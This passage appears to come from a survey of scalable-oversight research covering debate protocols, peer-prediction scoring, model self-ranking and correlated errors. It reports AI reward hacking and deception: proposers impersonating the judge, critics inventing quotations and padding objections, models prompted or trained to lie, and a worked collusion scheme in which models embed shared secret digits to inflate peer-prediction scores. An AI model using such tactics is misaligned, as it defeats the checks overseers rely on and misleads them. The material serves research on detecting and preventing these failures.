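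### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the splitting but no longer requires the critic to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, a *prover* breaks its claim into parts and an *estimator* says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to show that those probabilities are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability earns the prover a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
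2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims. A random draw picks one combination, which makes the larger claim come out as 1 (true) or 0 (false).
4. If the prover said "too low", it receives this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the reverse. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.
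5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from the second step. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

In the example with the enormous number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. The probability that the number is prime is then zero, although each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the judge could check a single range directly. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so it gains nothing on average. It could do better only if it knew where the factor was.

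The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the prover splits a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An honest prover that can answer all the smaller claims expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is. And for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward at or below

P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

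where P(correct) is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator does more computing. Leaving η aside, a prover that is right half the time can therefore expect at most half of what an honest one is guaranteed.

The honest prover's guarantee requires a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The favourable studies lose their majority only if at least a quarter of them are wrong, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof is certain to fail.

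Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With ten smaller claims in each of five rounds, a critic that guesses would need around 100,000 debates to expose one hidden error. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, to produce a useful training signal. A prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose, so the protocol can reject true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that proof-checking software could handle mathematical claims, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

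The computing that the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also builds the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on a question that people can't answer. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training might not find it. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.)

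### When the debaters have read something the judge hasn't

In 2018 Irving and colleagues could test only a very simple debate. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, named different digits and took turns revealing pixels to a small neural network that acted as the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, because the liar could then adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed.

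Later experiments used text, and the judge typically answered a question about a passage that only the debaters could read. Researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 led by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton, which found that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In Michael's study, many errors with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

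The consultants in that comparison had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described an AI judge from one experiment that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of cases, so hearing almost any opposing argument would help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to win debates. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while Michael reported no significant gain from training consultants.

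*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Quoting evidence is useful when a document is too long for anyone to read, but a person supervising a more capable model may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning is sound.

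### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with programming problems and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge saw the problem and an answer from a stronger model, the proposer. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, while in consultancy the proposer defended it alone. Nobody assigned either model a false position, so this was a fairer test than the earlier ones.

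The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. These are the differences between debate and consultancy:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
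| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This is valuable in training because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to produce more like it.

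Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. Under consultancy, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update that added mathematics, concluded that the judge also needs some minimum level of ability.

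Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts in the three successful pairings, where judges decided the same way with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, debate works because of its many rounds of reply, so these results support showing the judge one independent critique more than they support the full game that Irving and colleagues described.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

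Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they wanted to hear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Judges answered a more specific question, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of judges who instead questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

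The rise is statistically significant, but part of it may reflect the low starting point, since judges who guessed at random after the debate would have improved to about 50%. The final figure is consistent with 53 right answers from 92 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%. The debates seem to have corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges' final accuracy may not have been much better than chance.

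Combining the verdicts of several human judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. With no instruction about what to believe, the models answered alone and then again after reading the debate:

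| Judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate had little room to improve their accuracy and much more room to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

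When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. The model may have kept to the false belief because it was told to, which weakens the result as evidence about stubborn judges.

### Arguments that work whether or not they are true

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people judged debates where one side exploited a common bias. These biases included a preference for jargon or long answers, a failure to notice fallacies, and anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first thing one hears. The researchers predicted that each bias would shift verdicts towards the side that used it. AI judges have similar weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues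 cite earlier work that found that these judges favour long answers and that the order of the answers can sway them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a person or a language model tried to persuade a listener of a true or false answer. When the listener wasn't confident, language models argued as persuasively for falsehoods as for the truth. Falsehoods did worse only if the listener was already confident of the right answer. In one experiment, the truth had a significant advantage when people did the persuading, but not when language models did.

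These findings don't disprove the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a debate adds an opponent who can expose the lie. But judges who need a debate usually lack confidence, so they can't count on the truth to sound more convincing.

Even where true answers seem more persuasive, this may be because the model already believes them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. True answers will therefore tend to win if the model is usually right, but on a question where it is confidently wrong, the false answer would have the advantage.

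### Training models against a judge

Training tests a judge far more severely than a single debate, because the model tries many arguments and learns to repeat whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each final answer eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

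Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These were the highest accuracies on new problems:

| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
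| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key. The gain was small, at two percentage points. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, since the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the debaters. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues,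 in which the proposer's accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations from the proposer's solution. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal restored its accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and one critique. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training with a very weak judge than they did in the one-off verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

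Part of the difficulty is the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still have trouble persuading a judge that is erratic or slow to change its verdict.

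They also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. They call this a relatively mild test and leave tests of models that have learned to deceive to later work. All of these results come from mathematics, where a judge can check a calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect sound reasoning to be harder to tell from persuasion on questions of value or taste.

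### A safety case with missing steps

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a model trained by debate. The argument is that if honesty is the best way to win, and training finds the best way to win, the model should give honest answers nearly all the time. The paper applies this mainly to *low-stakes* uses, where a few bad actions can't cause a catastrophe by themselves. A model that is wrong 1% of the time might be acceptable for suggesting code that people will test, but not for taking actions that could do irreversible damage.

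The argument depends first on a judge whose rewards favour honesty. The theorems establish this only under assumptions such as stability, and the experiments show it only for some tasks and pairs of models. Buhl and colleagues say it is still unclear whether debate will work when the debaters have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that debaters might hide information in the smaller claims, and that the human judgements at the end of a debate may contain systematic errors.

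Elasky and colleagues point out that the safety case also assumes *convergence* and *exploration*. Convergence means that training settles on the strategies that are best in theory. Exploration means that the model tries a wide enough range of behaviour during training, since a reward can't reinforce an honest answer that the model never gives. Prover-estimator debate still needs both assumptions, because its guarantee is about the best strategies and not about how a model would learn them.

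Developers might also want to use debate repeatedly, with a trusted model overseeing a stronger one that then oversees the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. With a gap of that size, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the best of the other three methods tested. Even debate's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

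*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from how safety-critical industries use them. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a system they have already built. A developer who relied on debate would therefore have to retest whether the critic outperformed the judge, and whether the judge still checked the critic's claims, each time a stronger model replaced the old one.

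## Can AI models be checked by comparing their answers with one another's?

Debate requires someone who can tell which side was right. Qiu and colleagues remove this requirement by adapting peer prediction payments, which were designed for people. They score a language model by how much its answer helps predict another model's answer.

Two models, the *source* and the *target*, answer the same question separately. A third, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it gave, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

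ln Pr(target's answer, given source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Each model serves in turn as source and as target. The method never uses the expert to judge which answer is right, and despite its name, the expert can be the weakest model involved.

Suppose the models answer "yes" or "no", and their beliefs are related in the same way as the ten judges' signals. The target says "yes" 20% of the time overall, 40% of the time when the source believes "yes", and 15% of the time when the source believes "no". An expert that knows this and expects honesty gives the source these scores:

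| | Target says "yes" | Target says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Source says "yes" | ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 | ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 |
| Source says "no" | ln(0.15/0.2) = −0.29 | ln(0.85/0.8) = 0.06 |

A source that believes "yes" expects 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29 = 0.10 if it says "yes", and −0.08 if it says "no". A source that believes "no" expects 0.01 if it answers honestly and −0.14 if it lies.

The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the model's reasoning. The researchers first gave the expert some earlier questions with both models' answers, so that it could learn how the target tends to write. They then gave it the new question and the source's answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to the target's actual text.

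### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average score. The proof uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. An honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and distorting an answer can reduce that information but can't increase it.

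A model can also lie while keeping all the information in its answers. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert expected this, the scores would be the same as if every model had answered honestly.

Models trained on different data won't start with the same beliefs, so the second theorem lets the beliefs vary. It assumes that the models' and experts' beliefs are independent draws from one population and differ only by a limited amount. With enough models and experts, no model can then gain more than a small amount ε by lying. The number needed of each is

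[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ],

where I₀ limits how strongly one answer can point to another, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

This number can be very large. If I₀ and L₀ are both 2, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, a question with four possible answers needs about 3,000 models and as many experts. If the answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives more than three million of each. The main training experiment used four models and one expert. The expert was about a sixtieth of the models' size, so it is hard to treat it and the models as draws from one population. The case for the method must therefore rest mostly on the experiments.

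### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They had correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. To produce a deceptive model, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, on 50,000 false answers written by a model.

The researchers then tried to restore the accuracy that the deceptive model had lost. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered each question, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, then used 120,000 pairs to train the deceptive model to write answers more like the higher-scoring ones. It recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's direct verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had seven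 billion parameters.

The same training hardly changed a Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive. So the method seems to have restored answers the deceptive model could already give. That is useful against deception, but it does not show that the method can make an honest model more accurate.

Three of the four copies were honest, so the expert may simply have favoured whatever most of them said. Qiu and colleagues checked this in separate tests of the scoring, using models from different families or equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The scores still helped to identify the deceptive ones.

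### Small models that catch larger ones lying

The researchers did not train the models on the results of those scoring tests. They usually produced the lies by prompting for false but convincing answers, and deleted any caveats that would have revealed the lies. They also tested MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, and found similar patterns.

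They compared peer prediction with asking the small model directly to rate each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the small model's size, its ratings were worse than random guesses at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction generally did better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

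Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so a witness adds little. A less capable juror has to rely on the witness, so a true statement greatly improves her predictions and a false one makes them much worse.

Their more detailed results are less tidy. When the researchers ran honest and deceptive versions of one model side by side, these were the shares of questions on which the honest version scored higher:

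| Expert | Model being scored | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80% |
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-7B | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% |

The last row is one of the best results in the comparison, although the expert was nearly five times the size of the model it scored. The choice of expert therefore matters for reasons other than size. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it assumes that the same expert will do well on questions nobody can check.

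Honest answers can also be inaccurate. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. The researchers point out that even a good continuous score has a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation.

The method worked best in subjects where answers are easiest to check by other means. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

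### When most of the models lie

Both theorems cover the case where one model lies and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better.

The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert. Honest models still scored higher than the liars when two of the four models were lying, and the results were mixed when three were. In most of these groups, a liar would also have raised its score by switching to honesty while the others stayed as they were. If this holds for other experts, a coalition of liars would be unstable.

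These liars all followed the same instructions, but they were not trying to raise one another's scores. Models that tried to do so could score much higher. For example, every model could end its answer with the same ten digits, which it calculates from the wording of the question by a method too hard for the expert. Before reading the source's answer, the expert would give the target's digits a chance of one in ten billion. Afterwards, it could copy the digits from the source's answer, which would add about 23 to the source's score, compared with 0.69 for a match on "yes" in the example above.

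The theorems don't rule out this kind of collusion, just as the earlier ones don't stop students from grading essays by length. A developer could delete strings of digits, but models could use unusual wording as a code instead. Collusion is also easier when the expert is weak, because it can work out less for itself. Copies of one model might settle on a code without communicating, because they tend to respond to the same question in the same way. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

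### Other ways to score written answers

Peer prediction was hard to apply to written answers until language models could estimate how likely one text was given another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes what its authors believe were the first such mechanisms for written reports. They reward a peer reviewer according to how well a language model can predict someone else's review from hers. In tests, the mechanisms had some success in scoring good human reviews above ones written by language models. The theory depends on the model's predictions being close to the true probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that they may not be.

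*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) builds on that work to score the judgements that models write, again by estimating mutual information. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) compares three estimates of this kind with direct judging. One estimate uses the same model as the direct judge, GPT-4o-mini, but prompts it to identify how two texts are related instead of which is better. This estimate also replaces the logarithm with a measure that has a fixed upper limit, so ten secret digits could not earn 23 points, though they might still earn the maximum.

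Other researchers have turned the payments into training rewards. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a reward based on Kong's determinant and proves that truth-telling is a dominant strategy. As in the version for people, a model that consistently swaps its answers gets the same reward as one that answers truthfully.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has several models answer in turn, treats the last answer as their joint conclusion, and weights each model's training by how informative its response was about that conclusion. This lets the models train without an answer key. But if the joint conclusion is wrong, a response can be highly informative about it and still be wrong.

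*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's truth serum to try to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method scores responses in groups of 64. In one group, all the answers were the same but the predictions were still spread across options, and the group received a generous score instead of zero.

If a model answers "yes" in all 64 responses but predicts each time that only 60% will be "yes", then "yes" is surprisingly common, and each response earns ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, on the first part of the score. The penalty for the bad prediction is 0.51α, which cancels the reward only if α is 1. With a smaller α, training would reward the model for giving the same answer every time, as long as it kept underestimating how common that answer was.

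### Models that rank their own answers

Developers can also combine models' opinions of one another's work. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4o and Claude models answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told which model wrote each one. They combined the rankings with the *Kemeny–Young* method, which picks the order that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs of answers.

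They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. On a set of general questions, the combined ranking had a median correlation of 0.57 with the human ranking, while no single model's ranking had a correlation above 0.37. Over a whole set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.32 for a ranking by accuracy. However, six models are very few for a correlation, and ranking by accuracy did slightly better on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

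On the general questions, the models ranked themselves about 0.43 places higher, on average, than the other five ranked them. In mathematics, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself lower than the others did, at 3.2 on average compared with 2.6. Excluding self-rankings moved no model by more than about a third of a place in the combined order.

That is reassuring about bias but is little evidence about strategic ranking. A model could still improve its own position by ranking its strongest rivals last, as an applicant for telescope time could. Leaving out self-rankings would not prevent this. Gao and colleagues take the models' preferences as fixed and do not study incentives.

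Newer models show a larger preference for their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors and rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, because a model may rank its own answer highly when it is in fact better. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answers above 99% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked its answers the best.

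All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Showing the models who had written each answer reduced the preference by only 0.09 places, so they were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than to a name. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the preference was about 0.6 places. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows yet whether a model or its critics judged its work more accurately.

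A large panel dilutes this bias. If one judge in eight places its own answer 1.22 places too high, the answer's average rank improves by only 0.15. But Ansari and colleagues found that models from the same family favoured the family's answers by 1.27 places. Two such judges on a panel of eight would improve an answer's average rank by about 0.32. A company with four models on the panel could gain even more without any deliberate cheating.

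### Voting and discussion on market questions

When the question has a definite answer, the simplest way to combine models is a vote. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tried this on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, with Kalshi's own rulings as the answer key. Three models received the same search results for each question. (Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.)

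| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.11% |

The weighted vote answered 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek, the best single model. Kota calls this improvement significant, but the tests he reports compare voting against discussion, not against DeepSeek alone.

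His own figures don't support his explanation for the poor result for discussion, which is that confident models talked the others out of correct answers. Discussion changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Undoing these changes shows that each model in the discussion group was only 75% to 76% accurate before it saw the others' answers, compared with 81% to 82% when working alone. The first round was supposed to be identical to working alone, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompts. The experiment shows that discussion did not help, but it is weak evidence that discussion does harm.

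All three models agreed, with average confidence above 0.91, on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. A market could settle such questions automatically and send the rest to people. The 0.91 cutoff was the median confidence in the same data, so the accuracy figure still needs testing on new questions.

Agreement alone was much less reliable. The models were unanimous on 978 questions and wrong on 114 of them. Those 114 made up more than half of the majority vote's errors, and an organiser who sent only disagreements to a human would have missed them all.

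### Why shared mistakes are so damaging

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority answer should be right about 91% of the time. But Kota's majority was right 83% of the time because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows the effect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

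p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

DeepSeek was wrong on 17.6% of Kota's questions and Llama on 18.8%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 3.3% of the questions. With their actual correlation of 0.689, both are wrong on 13.5%.

Some of these failures came from gaps in the evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Giving each model its own search might have helped there, but it would help less with a question about Medicaid cuts, where the models had the relevant figures and all made the same overcautious inference.

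Adding more models helps little because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine model judges. By a standard formula, those nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

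Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model was wrong on 5.2% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, which caps the accuracy of any vote at 94.8%. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model had the right answer, though a voting rule would still have to find it.

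Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies, the obvious remedy for correlated errors, helps less than one might hope. They tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of opposite claims, mostly by reading the models' internal activity with simple classifiers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than correlation. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they are both wrong 9.8% of the time. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%.

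Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though they have no publicly known connection.

Like voting, peer prediction can favour a mistake that most models share, because a shared mistake makes answers easier to predict. Suppose most of the models have misread a question in the same way. The expert gives the target's wrong answer a 50% chance at first, 80% after reading a source that made the same mistake, and 30% after reading a source that got it right. The mistaken source scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the correct one scores ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51.

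Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can help the expert predict the answers of less informed targets, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This could work if the source explains the likely mistake in its reasoning and the expert can follow the explanation, but a correct answer alone doesn't give the expert that help.

Developers can catch some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Depending on how the researchers read the models' answers, it caught between 5% and 78% of the shared errors.

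### What a payment means to a model

A judge responds to a payment because she wants the money, but a score affects a model only through how somebody uses it. Qiu and colleagues say that their method gives models an incentive to be honest if either the developer trains them on the score or the models reason about how to maximise it.

If honest answers score higher, training makes them more likely even if the model doesn't know that the score exists. In the repair experiment, though, the training pairs were fixed in advance and most of the answers came from honest copies, so the model was learning to imitate answers that had done well among mostly honest peers. If a developer trained all the models together, their answers would change at the same time, and it would no longer be safe to assume that the others are honest. Copies that share parameters can't even deviate alone, because changing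 the parameters changes every copy.

If the developer only uses the score to evaluate finished models, the models may have no incentive to answer honestly. The score then detects lies to the extent that honest answers happen to predict one another better than dishonest ones do. The models in Qiu and colleagues' scoring tests lied because of a prompt or earlier training, and had no incentive to score well. A model that reasons about what its graders reward, as the late version of o3 seemed to, might become more honest if it knew about the test, or it might look for something like the ten digits.

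A model with a stake in the outcome raises the same problem as the shareholder. Suppose its training also includes a reward of 0.5 for a reassuring "no", perhaps because users like to hear it. In the yes/no example, a model that believes "yes" loses about 0.18 in peer prediction score by saying "no", so the developer would have to multiply that score by at least 2.7 for the honest answer to earn more reward overall. Qiu and colleagues trained their model first to deceive and then to be truthful, so the two rewards never competed. Training a model on both at once, with different weights, would show how large the honesty reward has to be in practice.
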